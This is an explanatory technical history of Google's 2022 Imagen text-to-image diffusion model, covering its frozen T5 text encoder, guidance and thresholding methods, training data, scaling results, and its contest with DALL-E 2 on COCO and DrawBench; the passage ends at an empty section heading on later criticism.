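# Google's Imagen (2022): How the Text-to-Image Model Worked, What It Showed and Why It Was Withheld

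## Text-to-image models in spring 2022 and how Imagen works

Imagen is a text-to-image model, which generates a picture to match a written description. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022) introduced it in May 2022. The fourteen researchers, from the Brain team at Google Research, presented the work later that year at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Google published sample pictures but did not release the model.

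Shortly before Imagen, OpenAI had described two similar systems, GLIDE in December 2021 and DALL-E 2 in April 2022. All three are diffusion models, which start from a grid of random noise and remove the noise step by step until a picture remains. All three generate a small picture first and then enlarge it. They differ most in the text encoder, the component that turns a prompt into lists of numbers (embeddings) that the image model can use.

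### How GLIDE and DALL-E 2 handled the prompt

Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), in *GLIDE*, trained a text encoder from scratch alongside the image model. The encoder was a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, with about 1.2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and it learned about language only from image captions. DALL-E 2 relied on CLIP, an OpenAI model that Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million images with their captions. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which outputs a single vector. Training adjusts both so that a caption's vector lies close to the vector of its own image and far from those of the other images in the batch. DALL-E 2, which Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022) described in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional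 Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, generates images in two stages. First, a "prior", a diffusion model with a billion parameters, generates a plausible CLIP image vector from the caption. Then a decoder adapted from GLIDE generates an image to match that vector.

Ramesh and colleagues tested whether the prior helped, using small versions of their system. A decoder that worked directly from CLIP's text vector scored 9.16 on FID, an automatic measure of how closely generated images resemble real ones (lower is better). The two-stage system, which included the prior, scored 7.99, and human raters preferred its pictures for photorealism 57% of the time. They preferred it for matching the caption only 53.1% of the time, with a margin of error of 3.1 points, so the prior improved caption matching little, if at all. The team also kept GLIDE's text pathway in the decoder, hoping it would pick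 up things CLIP misses, such as which adjective belongs to which noun, but it helped little.

Imagen has no prior. Its image model works from the text embeddings directly, and Google Research's *Imagen*, the project's web page, calls it "much simpler" than DALL-E 2 for that reason. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history of the field, agrees that the architecture is simpler, while noting how large a language model it leans on. The sizes, in parameters, compare like this:

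| | GLIDE | DALL-E 2 | Imagen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of text embeddings | own encoder, 1.2 billion | CLIP, plus a prior of 1 billion | T5-XXL encoder, 4.6 billion |
| Model that draws at 64×64 pixels | 2.3 billion | 3.5 billion, including GLIDE's text pathway | 2 billion |
| Model that enlarges to 256×256 | 1.5 billion | 700 million | 600 million |
| Model that enlarges to 1024×1024 | none | 300 million | 400 million |

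### From the prompt to embeddings

Imagen first passes a prompt, such as the paper's example "A brain riding a rocketship heading towards the moon," through the encoder of T5-XXL, a Google language model trained only on text. The encoder splits the prompt into words and pieces of words and outputs a sequence of embeddings, with one vector for each piece. CLIP would compress the whole caption into a single vector.

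In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues trained T5 to fill in blanks in about 750 gigabytes of English text from the web. For example, given "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week" with "for inviting" and "last" removed, the model has to produce the missing words. T5 has an encoder that processes the incomplete sentence and a decoder that writes out the missing parts. Imagen uses only the encoder, in which every position can draw on every other position, so the vector for "riding" depends on both "brain" before it and "rocketship" after it. CLIP's text encoder works left to right, and its standard version is much smaller, at 63 million parameters. Radford and colleagues had found that CLIP's performance depended less on the capacity of its text encoder than on that of its image encoder, so they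 scaled up the text encoder only modestly.

Google's team froze T5, leaving its parameters unchanged while they trained the rest of Imagen. They gave simplicity as the reason, but freezing also greatly reduces computation. Ordinarily, each training step would run the captions through the encoder, work out how each of its 4.6 billion parameters should change, and hold the intermediate results in memory. A frozen encoder always produces the same embeddings for the same caption, so the team could compute them once, store them, and train the image models from the stored copies. The encoder therefore adds almost no computation during training, even though it has more parameters than Imagen's three image models combined. When someone generates a picture, the encoder needs to run only once per prompt, while the image models run again at every denoising step. The drawback is that image training cannot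 correct T5, so if its embeddings omit something a picture needs, the image models have to work without it.

The embeddings enter the image model by two routes. In the first, the model condenses the sequence into a single vector and adds it to the signal that indicates how noisy the current image is. The second is cross-attention, which takes place inside Imagen's denoising network. This network is a U-Net, which shrinks the image in stages to a coarse grid of feature vectors and then expands it again, with skip connections that carry detail from the shrinking half to the expanding half. At the stages where the grid measures 32×32, 16×16 or 8×8, the network computes a relevance score for every embedding in the prompt at each position. It then gives that position a mixture of the embeddings weighted by those scores. A position where the rocket is forming can draw mostly on "rocketship", while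 one in the corner draws on "moon".

Saharia and colleagues compared cross-attention with two versions that reduced the whole prompt to a single vector, one using a plain average of the embeddings and the other a learned weighted average. Both did noticeably worse on image quality and on image-text alignment, or how well the picture matches the prompt. GLIDE had already fed its own token embeddings into attention layers in much the same way, but Imagen used a different text encoder.

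### Denoising and guidance

The 2-billion-parameter base model draws the picture at 64×64 pixels. To train it, the team took an image $\mathbf{x}$, with pixel values scaled to lie between −1 and 1, mixed in random noise $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$, and had the network estimate the clean image from the noisy one and the caption's embeddings $\mathbf{c}$. The training objective is to make this quantity small:

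$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,w_t\,\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_\theta(\mathbf{z}_t,\mathbf{c})\rVert^2\,\big]$$

Here $\mathbf{z}_t=\alpha_t\mathbf{x}+\sigma_t\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is the noisy image and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the clean image $\mathbf{x}$. The expression is the squared error of that estimate, averaged ($\mathbb{E}$) over images, captions, random noise $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ and noise levels. The number $t$, drawn at random between 0 and 1, sets the noise level through $\alpha_t$, which scales the image, and $\sigma_t$, which scales the noise. The factor $w_t$ gives some noise levels more weight than others. In practice the network estimates the noise, $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}_\theta$, and the image estimate is calculated from it as $\hat{\mathbf{x}} = (\mathbf{z}_t - \sigma_t\boldsymbol{\epsilon}_\theta)/\alpha_t$.

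To generate the brain on its rocketship, Imagen starts at $t=1$ with pure noise. The network estimates the finished picture, the sampling procedure uses that estimate to produce a slightly less noisy image, and these two steps repeat until $t=0$.

To make pictures follow the prompt well, Imagen needs classifier-free guidance as well as the text embeddings. Saharia and colleagues write that the model "depends critically" on this technique, which Ho and Salimans first presented at a workshop in 2021 and described in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). An older method trained a separate classifier on noisy images and nudged each denoising step towards pictures that the classifier would label correctly. But a classifier can label an image correctly while ignoring most of it, as *Generative Models* (2026) explains, so a correct label does not guarantee a good picture. Ho and Salimans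 dropped the classifier and instead removed the label from a random share of the training examples, so that one network learned to denoise both with and without it. Imagen does the equivalent by replacing the text embeddings with zeros 10% of the time during training.

At each generation step the network then makes two noise estimates, one with the prompt and one without, and the sampler combines them:

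$$\tilde{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}_\theta(\mathbf{z}_t,\mathbf{c}) = w\,\boldsymbol{\epsilon}_\theta(\mathbf{z}_t,\mathbf{c}) + (1-w)\,\boldsymbol{\epsilon}_\theta(\mathbf{z}_t)$$

The guidance weight $w$ controls how strongly the prompt steers the step (it has nothing to do with $w_t$ above). Suppose that for one pixel value the estimate is 0.3 with the prompt and 0.2 without it. At a weight of 5 the result is 5 × 0.3 − 4 × 0.2 = 0.7. Another way to get there is to start from the no-prompt estimate and go five times as far as the gap between the two: 0.2 + 5 × 0.1. A weight of 1 returns the plain 0.3 and switches guidance off. (Ho and Salimans count differently, so a weight of 4 in their paper is a weight of 5 here.)

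More guidance reduces variety, because the samples concentrate on the images that most obviously fit the prompt. The best setting depends on the purpose. For the paper's FID score on COCO, a public set of captioned photographs, the team used a guidance weight of 1.35 in the base model and 8 in the enlarging stages. The base weight is probably so low because FID heavily penalises a lack of variety, as Ramesh and colleagues point out. For some of the sample pictures of an astronaut on a horse, the team used a weight of 5 throughout.

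### Keeping pixel values in range

Earlier work had found that strong guidance produces garish, unnatural pictures. Saharia and colleagues traced this to pixel values that leave the range from −1 to 1, and the worked example above shows how that can happen. Suppose the noise level has $\alpha_t = 0.6$ and $\sigma_t = 0.8$, and the pixel's current noisy value is −0.3. The estimate with the prompt, 0.3, implies a clean value of (−0.3 − 0.8 × 0.3)/0.6 = −0.9. The estimate without the prompt implies about −0.77, so both values are within the range. The guided estimate of 0.7 implies about −1.43, which is below the value for black, −1.

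No training image contains such a value. The sampler builds the next noisy image from this estimate and feeds it back to the network, which must then denoise an image unlike any in its training data. The errors build up over many steps, and sometimes the process diverges.

The obvious fix is to clip the pixel values, setting anything above 1 to 1 and anything below −1 to −1. Saharia and colleagues call this static thresholding. Earlier diffusion code had done it without much comment, but they found it essential at high guidance weights, where it prevents blank images. The images still look garish, because clipping moves every out-of-range value to exactly 1 or −1 and erases the differences between them.

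Their alternative, dynamic thresholding, rescales the image. At each step the sampler finds a value $s$ such that nearly all pixels have an absolute value below it. If $s$ is greater than 1, the sampler clips to the range from $-s$ to $s$ and divides everything by $s$. If not, it only clips to the usual range. With $s = 2$, three pixel values come out as follows:

| Estimated value | After clipping | After dynamic thresholding |
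|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2.0 | 1 | 1 |

Clipping makes 1.5 and 2.0 identical, which loses any detail in the difference. Rescaling keeps them apart, but it also changes values that were already in range, such as 0.5. In one published comparison, the team set $s$ at the 99.5th percentile. About 61 of the 12,288 values in a 64×64 colour image would still hit the limit at each step, so a few extreme pixels cannot dim the whole picture. In tests on the base model, dynamic thresholding gave clearly better CLIP scores (an automatic measure of image-text alignment, where higher is better) than clipping, with FID as good or better over a wide range of guidance weights.

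### Enlarging the picture

At this point the picture of the brain and its rocketship has 4,096 pixels, and the final version has 256 times as many. Imagen enlarges it with a cascade, a chain of diffusion models in which each enlarges the output of the one before. A 600-million-parameter model goes from 64×64 to 256×256, and a 400-million-parameter model goes from there to 1024×1024. Ho, Saharia and colleagues, several of whom went on to build Imagen, had worked out this approach in *Cascaded Diffusion Models for High Fidelity Image Generation* (2021). They argued that most of the parameters should go to the low resolutions, which matter most for quality and take the least compute to train on. Each enlarging model starts from noise at its output resolution and also receives the smaller picture, stretched to that size and stacked with the noisy image as extra input channels.

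In a cascade, the enlarging model trains on shrunken real photographs, but during generation it receives another model's output and may sharpen the flaws in it as if they were content. To reduce this problem, Ho and colleagues deliberately degraded the small pictures during training, with noise at low resolutions and blur at higher ones. Imagen uses noise at both enlarging stages, a technique called noise conditioning augmentation. Each training example gets a random noise level between 0 and 1. That much noise is added to the small picture, and the network receives the level as an extra input, so it learns how much to rely on the picture at each level. During generation, the user can choose the level.

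Training with the noise improved both CLIP score and FID. At generation time, adding no noise gave the best FID at every guidance weight, but the team used levels of 0.1 to 0.3 for what they considered their best samples. They reasoned that some noise removes artefacts and lets the enlarging model vary its output more. Noise also increases the influence of the prompt, because a model given a degraded picture has to rely more on the text. In one demonstration, they generated a small image from a prompt beginning "A photo of" and then gave both enlarging models a prompt beginning "An oil painting of", which changed the style of the finished picture.

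This may also explain why Google's findings differ from OpenAI's. Ramesh and colleagues found no benefit from giving the caption to DALL-E 2's enlarging models and left it out, whereas Saharia and colleagues call text cross-attention in their last stage critical. DALL-E 2's training corrupted the small pictures only slightly, so its enlarging models had little need for the caption.

For both enlarging stages the team redesigned the network and called the result Efficient U-Net. They made three changes:

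- They moved parameters from the high-resolution blocks of the network to the low-resolution ones. The coarsest levels have eight residual blocks (the network's basic processing unit) where a standard U-Net has two or three. Extra capacity costs much less memory there, because the grid is small.
- They multiplied the skip connections by $1/\sqrt{2}$. With so many blocks, this made training converge considerably faster.
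- They swapped the order of operations. A standard U-Net applies its convolutions (small filters that slide over the grid) before it shrinks the grid, and after it expands it. Efficient U-Net shrinks first and expands last, so the filters always run on the smaller grid. The team saw no loss of quality from this.

The new network ran two to three times as fast as the old one and reached better results in fewer training steps. For the last stage, Google's researchers also removed self-attention, which compares every position in the grid with every other and takes a great deal of computation on large images. Without it, they could train the model on 256×256 crops of large pictures and then run it on whole ones.

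### Training data and hardware

Imagen was trained on image-text pairs from two sources. About 460 million came from datasets internal to Google, which the paper describes only as existing collections of images with English alt-text, the short descriptions that web pages attach to pictures. About 400 million more came from LAION-400M, a public dataset in which auditors had found pornographic and racist material. Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021, *LAION-400M*) assembled that dataset from Common Crawl, an archive of the web. They took every image that had alt-text, discarded very short texts and very small files, removed duplicates, and used CLIP to compare each image with its text, keeping only pairs with a similarity of at least 0.3. Nearly half of Imagen's training pairs had therefore been filtered using CLIP, although Imagen's text encoder was developed independently of CLIP.

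Of the 413 million samples in that half, Schuhmann and colleagues count only 9.6 million that measure at least 1,024 pixels on both sides, so few could serve as full-size examples for the last stage. Imagen still had far more data than its closest rival, DALL-E 2, whose prior, decoder and enlarging models trained on about 250 million images, less than a third of Imagen's total. Any comparison of the two systems therefore reflects the difference in data as well as the difference in design.

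The team trained all three of Imagen's diffusion models for 2.5 million steps, with 2,048 examples per step. That comes to about 5.1 billion examples, or roughly six passes through the data if the team sampled it evenly. Training used 256 TPU-v4 chips, Google's processors for machine learning, for the base model and 128 for the enlarging models. The team saw no sign of overfitting and thought longer training might have improved the results.

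## The finding that a larger text encoder mattered most, and how it has held up

The Imagen paper's best-known claim is that enlarging the text encoder improved both image quality and image-text alignment "much more than" enlarging the image model did. Saharia and colleagues encouraged other researchers to try even bigger language models, and many have. The claim rests on two series of small training runs, and a separate comparison by human raters supports the choice of T5 over CLIP.

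### The original experiments

In the first series, the team trained a 64×64 U-Net with 300 million parameters several times, changing only the frozen text encoder. They tried two sizes of BERT (an earlier Google language model with at most 340 million parameters), five sizes of T5, and the text encoder of one CLIP model, ViT-L/14. For each encoder, they generated images from COCO captions at 13 guidance weights between 1 and 10 and plotted CLIP score against FID as a curve. A better encoder reaches a higher CLIP score at the same FID, and the larger versions of T5 had better curves.

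In the second series, the team varied the U-Net's size from 300 million to 2 billion parameters and trained each version for 400,000 steps. The curves improved again, but by less than in the first series.

T5-XXL and CLIP came out about equal on COCO. The team then compared them on DrawBench, a set of about 200 harder prompts in 11 categories that they had put together for human raters. The 300-million-parameter models did so poorly on these prompts that the team trained new U-Nets with 1 billion parameters, one for each encoder. Raters clearly preferred the T5-XXL version, especially for alignment, where it won in all 11 categories. (The paper's main text claims all 11 categories without qualification, but its appendix makes the claim only for alignment.)

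### How far the experiments support the claim

The text encoders varied in size far more than the U-Nets. The largest T5 encoder has 4.6 billion parameters and the smallest has at most 60 million, a factor of at least 77, while the U-Net grew by a factor of 6.7. The encoder therefore doubled in size at least six times and the U-Net fewer than three, so the encoder could have produced a larger total gain but a smaller gain per doubling. The U-Nets also trained for less than a sixth of the 2.5 million steps that the final Imagen received, and the larger ones may have had more to gain from further training.

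Compute is a better argument for enlarging the encoder. Because the encoder was frozen, moving from the smallest T5 to the largest added almost nothing to the compute needed for training, whereas a U-Net with seven times the parameters takes several times as much compute to train and run. Google already had T5-XXL, so enlarging the encoder took less additional compute than enlarging the U-Net, whatever the gain per doubling in size.

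The scores are also imperfect. Saharia and colleagues note that FID does not fully match perceived quality and that CLIP is bad at counting. CLIP score might also be too high for a model that takes its embeddings from CLIP. More importantly, the COCO scores showed no difference between T5-XXL and CLIP, although human raters saw a large one on harder prompts. The curves for encoder size and U-Net size come from the same COCO test, so they may miss much of the effect of scaling either one on difficult prompts. The team also needed a bigger U-Net before DrawBench showed a difference between the encoders, which suggests that U-Net size matters a good deal on those prompts.

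T5-XXL and CLIP's text encoder differ in size as well as in training. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) puts CLIP's text encoder at about 124 million parameters, which makes T5-XXL about 37 times as large. CLIP still matched T5-XXL on COCO, so training on captioned images seems to be a very efficient way to learn simple captions. On DrawBench, T5-XXL could have won because it learned from ordinary text or simply because it was bigger. Comparing CLIP with a T5 of the same size on DrawBench would have helped to separate these explanations, but the Imagen paper reports no such comparison.

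### Spelling, captions and larger image models

Later in 2022, a Google group that included three of Imagen's creators found a weakness in T5's handling of spelling that extra size fixed only slowly (Liu, Garrette and colleagues, 2022, *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering*). T5 receives text as words and pieces of words, so it has no direct access to the letters. The group tested how well a decoder could learn to spell words from the output of a frozen encoder. The decoder spelled 14% of very common English words correctly with T5-Base and 66% with T5-XXL. With the Base version of ByT5, a related model that reads text byte by byte, it spelled 97% correctly.

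The group then trained five versions of Imagen's base model with different encoders and used each to generate signs bearing particular words. The ByT5 versions were more accurate than the T5 versions by at least 25 percentage points on common words and 30 on rare ones, even when the ByT5 encoder was 43% smaller than T5-XXL's. On DrawBench, however, raters judged that the T5-XXL version's images matched the prompt better than the ByT5 versions' on 60% of prompts, although the largest ByT5 encoder has 9 billion parameters. ByT5 had been trained on roughly 70 times less English, which may explain the result, and the group had not tuned the guidance weight.

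Using T5-XXL together with a small ByT5 encoder of 220 million parameters worked best. Spelling was far better than with T5-XXL alone, and alignment was about as good. Adding ByT5 increased the encoder size by 4.8% and largely fixed the spelling problem, which had remained after a nearly fourfold increase from T5-XL to T5-XXL.

Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 3 provided a test of what T5 adds to CLIP. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, gave the model T5-XXL and two CLIP text encoders, one of them much larger than the CLIP encoder Imagen's team had tried. When people compared its pictures with and without T5, the version without T5 won 50% of the time on aesthetics (a tie), 46% on following the prompt and 38% on written text. So T5 mattered mainly for spelling. This may be compatible with Liu and colleagues' results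 because CLIP also receives text in pieces and presumably spells even worse than T5.

Esser and colleagues also enlarged the image model while keeping the text encoders the same. Their model is a diffusion transformer, which denoises images with a transformer instead of a U-Net. They measured it on GenEval, an automatic test of whether a picture contains the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. As the model grew from 18 layers to 38 (8 billion parameters), the overall score rose from 0.58 to 0.68 and the score for positions rose from 0.16 to 0.40. Enlarging the image model alone therefore improved object placement, a skill one might credit to the text encoder.

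Better captions helped too. Web alt-text often omits the background, the layout and any visible writing, so the team replaced half of the captions with machine-written descriptions. In a smaller model, this raised the overall GenEval score from 43% to 50% and the position score from 6.5% to 18%. Imagen trained on the original alt-text, so its encoder may have been partly compensating for poor captions.

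In *On the Scalability of Diffusion-based Text-to-Image Generation*, Li, Zou and colleagues at Amazon (2024) examined the image model more systematically. They trained image models with 0.4 to 4 billion parameters, most of them U-Nets, all with the same CLIP text encoder. Alignment improved with size, but it differed clearly between U-Nets of similar size. Adding transformer blocks, the parts of the network in which the image draws on the text, improved alignment more per parameter than widening the network. One redesigned U-Net performed about as well as another nearly twice its size. Because the study never varied the text encoder, it cannot show whether enlarging the encoder or the image model helps more. It does show that this comparison depends on how the U-Net is enlarged, which a single curve for "U-Net size" doesn't capture.

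### Smaller encoders and newer language models

If T5-XXL is bigger than image generation requires, a smaller encoder should be able to replace it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Down Text Encoders of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tried this with Flux, a 12-billion-parameter image model that uses T5-XXL. They first trained small T5 encoders to reproduce T5-XXL's embeddings. This failed because the small encoder gave "rat", "cat" and "man" the same embedding. They then fed Flux the same noisy image twice, once with each encoder's embeddings, and trained the small encoder until Flux's two predictions were close. This way the small encoder had to learn only what affects the picture.

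| Encoder in Flux | Size of full T5 model | FID | Colour score | Shape score | Sentences spelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-XXL | 11 billion | 22.4 | 79.1 | 57.2 | 51.2% |
| T5-XL | 3 billion | 23.2 | 77.8 | 54.9 | 48.8% |
| T5-Base | 220 million | 24.3 | 73.4 | 43.5 | 35.6% |
| T5-Small | 60 million | 25.1 | 72.6 | 39.6 | 9.3% |

The colour and shape scores measure whether each object has the attributes that the prompt assigns to it. T5-XL scores only slightly lower than T5-XXL. Wang, Liu and colleagues say that T5-Base, with a fiftieth of T5-XXL's parameters, gives images of comparable quality, and 20 people who compared pairs of pictures judged 83% of the pairs to be ties. But T5-Base's shape score drops by nearly 14 points, a substantial loss, and its spelling suffers even more.

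These results don't directly contradict Imagen's. The small encoders learned from T5-XXL through an image model that had been trained with it, whereas Saharia and colleagues used small T5 models without further training. A small encoder can apparently represent most of the information needed to generate a picture, but a large one may still be the easiest source of it. Users also save considerable memory with a small encoder, since even a frozen one has to be loaded to run the model. T5-XXL occupied 11 gigabytes in this test and T5-Base 0.3.

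The most careful comparison of encoders came from researchers at NVIDIA and two universities. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation*, trained 27 image models with 12 text encoders, using the same U-Net design, data and training schedule each time. Most of the encoders were modern large language models, which learn by predicting the next word. For each of 1,600 difficult prompts, another AI model, GPT-4o, judged how well the picture matched. The average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, include these:

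| Text encoder | Parameters | Using its last layer | Averaging all its layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | 354 million | 0.622 | not reported |
| T5-XXL | 4.6 billion | 0.741 | 0.747 |
| Mistral-7B | 7 billion | 0.675 | 0.769 |
| gte-Qwen2 | 7 billion | 0.482 | not reported |
| bge-Gemma2 | 9 billion | 0.737 | 0.789 |

T5-XXL beat CLIP by a wide margin, as it had with Imagen's raters, but the two encoders again differ in both size and training, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Among the language models, size did not predict scores well. When only the last layer was used, as is usual, all of them scored below the smaller T5-XXL, and gte-Qwen2 scored below CLIP, which has a twentieth of its parameters. (gte-Qwen2 and bge-Gemma2 are language models that other developers had fine-tuned to produce embeddings.) A language model's last layers specialise in predicting the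 next word, so Wang, Ge and colleagues rescaled the output of every layer and averaged the results. This raised Mistral-7B's score from 0.675 to 0.769 without changing its size.

Within a model family, size did help. Going from 2 to 9 billion parameters raised Gemma 2's score from 0.640 to 0.710, and going from 1.5 to 7 billion raised Qwen2's from 0.655 to 0.683, though Qwen2 got no better at prompts with negation. So the narrower version of Imagen's finding, that a bigger encoder of the same kind gives better alignment, held up for U-Nets three years later. But averaging Mistral's layers raised the score more than either increase in size did.

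### Whether the image model can do the reading itself

Spingarn and colleagues asked what image models use from the text embeddings. They replaced each word's embedding with an average of that word's embeddings at the same position in unrelated sentences. The average still identifies the word and its position but contains nothing about the rest of the prompt. If an image model can still distinguish "a white box on a black box" from "a black box on a white box", it must be working out the relation itself from the order of the words.

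Three diffusion transformers, including Stable Diffusion 3, largely managed this. For most combinations of model and test set, an AI judge rated the pictures from the stripped embeddings as no worse than the normal ones in at least 65% of cases. The normal pictures were rated no worse than the stripped ones in only 70% to 90% of cases, with ties counting for both. The stripped embeddings did badly on written text and less well on very long prompts.

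Two older U-Net models almost always failed, with success rates of 0.2% and 4%. Those models also used different text encoders, so Spingarn and colleagues ran a synthetic test on a U-Net and a diffusion transformer, each using the same frozen T5 text encoder. The transformer scored 68% and the U-Net 26%.

The best explanation of why Imagen's result looked so strong may be that its image model was a U-Net. U-Nets seem to need text embeddings that already capture how the words relate, while a diffusion transformer can do more of that work itself. The stripped embeddings were still averages of a large encoder's output, so they don't show that a small encoder is enough.

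*Scaling Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) also reports gains from a larger text encoder, in this case a language model increased to 7 billion parameters, whereas an earlier study had found little benefit. The paper suggests that the results differ because its image models were much larger, at up to 9.8 billion parameters, and because it fine-tuned the language model instead of freezing it. If so, the gain from a larger encoder depends partly on the size of the image model, and there is no single answer to which matters more. The same experiments showed diminishing returns from image models beyond about 6 billion parameters.

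*Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), the report on an openly available image model, likewise found that GenEval scores rose as a frozen encoder grew from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The model's developers also warn against trusting GenEval, because OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, the model people liked best of the six they compared, scored only in the middle. One version of their model scored 0.92, while the stronger version they released scored 0.85. The rising scores are therefore weaker evidence for larger encoders than they appear.

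### What current systems kept and what they dropped

Many image models still follow Imagen in taking their text embeddings from a language model that someone else trained for another purpose. A few still use the same one. The research model in *Unifying Contrastive and Generative Objectives for Visual Understanding and Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) has a frozen T5-XXL, followed by six trainable layers that adapt its embeddings. Most have moved to newer language models:

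- FLUX.2, the successor to Flux, has versions that use Mistral, with about 24 billion parameters, or Qwen.
- The model in *Lens* (2026) uses OpenAI's GPT-OSS, which has 20 billion parameters but activates only about 3 billion for each token. The developers chose it after comparing four language models. With a strong one, the image model learned faster and could follow prompts in other languages after training only on English captions.
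- Boogu-Image uses Qwen3-VL-8B, a model trained on both images and text, so the old choice between T5's kind of training and CLIP's no longer applies neatly.

Newer and larger text encoders still don't always work better. *i1* (2026) found that T5Gemma, a recent Google model with a separate encoder like T5's, outperformed the 2- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL. Enlarging the trainable layers between the encoder and the image model also helped.

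In Imagen, the text encoder was the only language model involved. Some of the work of understanding a prompt now happens before the text encoder receives it. Boogu-Image, for example, can have a language model rewrite the user's request as a fuller description. On one recent benchmark, its "thinking" version, which does this, scored 53.7, compared with 51.0 for the same base model without the rewriting.

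Most systems now use latent diffusion instead of a cascade. A separate network, the autoencoder, compresses images into a small grid of numbers, the diffusion model works on that grid, and the autoencoder turns the result back into pixels. Stable Diffusion 3's autoencoder shrinks each side of the picture by a factor of eight and stores 16 numbers per position. This reduces a 1024×1024 colour picture from about 3.1 million numbers to 262,000, so one diffusion model can handle the whole picture without separate enlarging stages. The disadvantage is that the autoencoder can lose fine detail, such as small faces, which more training of the diffusion model can't restore. Google made the same change, and its 2024 report on Imagen 3 describes a latent diffusion model.

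Dynamic thresholding largely disappeared along with the cascade, since the compressed numbers have no fixed black and white limits to exceed. Classifier-free guidance and computing embeddings in advance both stayed in wide use. Esser and colleagues computed embeddings in advance for their entire training set.

Some newer systems have no separate text encoder. Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0 processes text and generates images within one multimodal model, and Google's Nano Banana image models are part of Gemini, its general-purpose model family. Google and OpenAI disclose little about how their best image systems work, so outsiders cannot repeat Imagen's experiment on them, which enlarged one part while holding the other fixed.

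## The contest with DALL-E 2 and the dispute over language understanding

Google announced Imagen about a month after DALL-E 2 appeared. Saharia and colleagues reported that Imagen beat DALL-E 2 on COCO, then the standard test, and on DrawBench, their own set of prompts. They also credited Imagen with "a deep level of language understanding". Critics soon disputed this, citing a prompt whose meaning Imagen had reversed.

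### Results on COCO

The team drew 30,000 captions at random from COCO, generated a picture for each, and computed FID against COCO's photographs. Imagen scored 7.27, DALL-E 2 10.39 and GLIDE 12.24. None of the three had trained on COCO. Imagen also did slightly better than Make-A-Scene, a Meta model that had trained on COCO and scored 7.55.

To calculate FID, researchers pass both sets of pictures through Inception, a network that learned to classify photographs, and record its internal features. They summarise each set by the mean $\mu$ of its features and their covariance $\Sigma$ (how the features vary together), and then compare the real set $r$ with the generated set $g$:

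$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

The FID formula doesn't use captions, so Imagen's score would still be 7.27 if its pictures were shuffled and each was paired with the wrong caption.

People also judged Imagen on 200 COCO captions, but only against real photographs, so FID is the only COCO measure that compares it with DALL-E 2. Raters saw Imagen's picture next to the real photograph and chose the one that looked more real. If they couldn't tell the two apart, they would pick Imagen's half the time. They picked it 39.5% of the time, or 43.9% when the team left out captions that mention people, whom Imagen drew less well.

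To measure alignment, raters said whether the caption accurately described a picture. "Yes" was worth 100 points, "somewhat" 50 and "no" 0. Imagen's pictures averaged 91.4 and the real photographs 91.9, a gap about as large as the margins of error. On captions this simple, a better model could hardly have scored higher.

### DrawBench

These are DrawBench's 11 categories, with an example prompt from each:

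| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Colours | "A black apple and a green backpack." |
| Counting | "Three cats and one dog sitting on the grass." |
| Conflicting (implausible interactions) | "A horse riding an astronaut." |
| Positions | "A car on the left of a bus." |
| Written text | "A sign that says 'Text to Image'." |
| Descriptions (a definition in place of the word) | "A mechanical or electrical device for measuring time." |
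| Rare words | "Octothorpe." |
| Misspellings | "Tcennis rpacket." |
| From the paper on the first DALL-E | "A triangular purple flower pot." |
| From Marcus and colleagues | "A pear cut into seven pieces arranged in a ring." |
| From Reddit | "A medieval painting of the wifi not working." |

For each prompt, a rater saw eight random pictures from each of two models. The rater chose the set of higher quality and the set that better represented the caption, or answered "indifferent". Each category had 25 raters, for a total of 275. The team kept all of them, partly to save time and partly because it considered the task straightforward, although on COCO it had dropped raters who got more than a fifth of the control questions wrong.

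Raters preferred Imagen to DALL-E 2 for quality in all 11 categories, but clearly preferred it for alignment in only 7. Imagen's lead was especially large in categories including colours, positions and written text. OpenAI had already admitted in its own paper that DALL-E 2 was poor at attaching colours to the right objects and at spelling, so those wins are easy to believe. The overall alignment result therefore depends on how many of the prompts test these weaknesses.

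Google wrote the test, ran both models and recruited the raters, so it had many chances to tilt the result, even unintentionally. It reduced this risk by publishing all the prompts, showing raters randomly chosen pictures instead of its best ones, and taking three categories from outside sources. One category came from *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2* (Marcus, Davis and Aaronson, 2022), which tested DALL-E 2 on 14 deliberately difficult prompts, with ten pictures for each. At least one picture was fully correct for 5 of the prompts, but all ten were correct for none. Imagen also did not win clearly on alignment in four categories, which suggests that Google did not simply pick prompts that would favor it. But outsiders could not run Imagen on their own prompts, so they could not check whether its lead extended beyond DrawBench.

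The paper won one of 13 Outstanding Paper awards in the main track of NeurIPS 2022. In *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Awards* (Agarwal, Oh and colleagues, 2022), the organisers praised the pairing of an "independently trained large language model" with an image decoder, and predicted that separating the two would become a dominant approach. They did not mention DrawBench or DALL-E 2.

### Later criticism and newer tests

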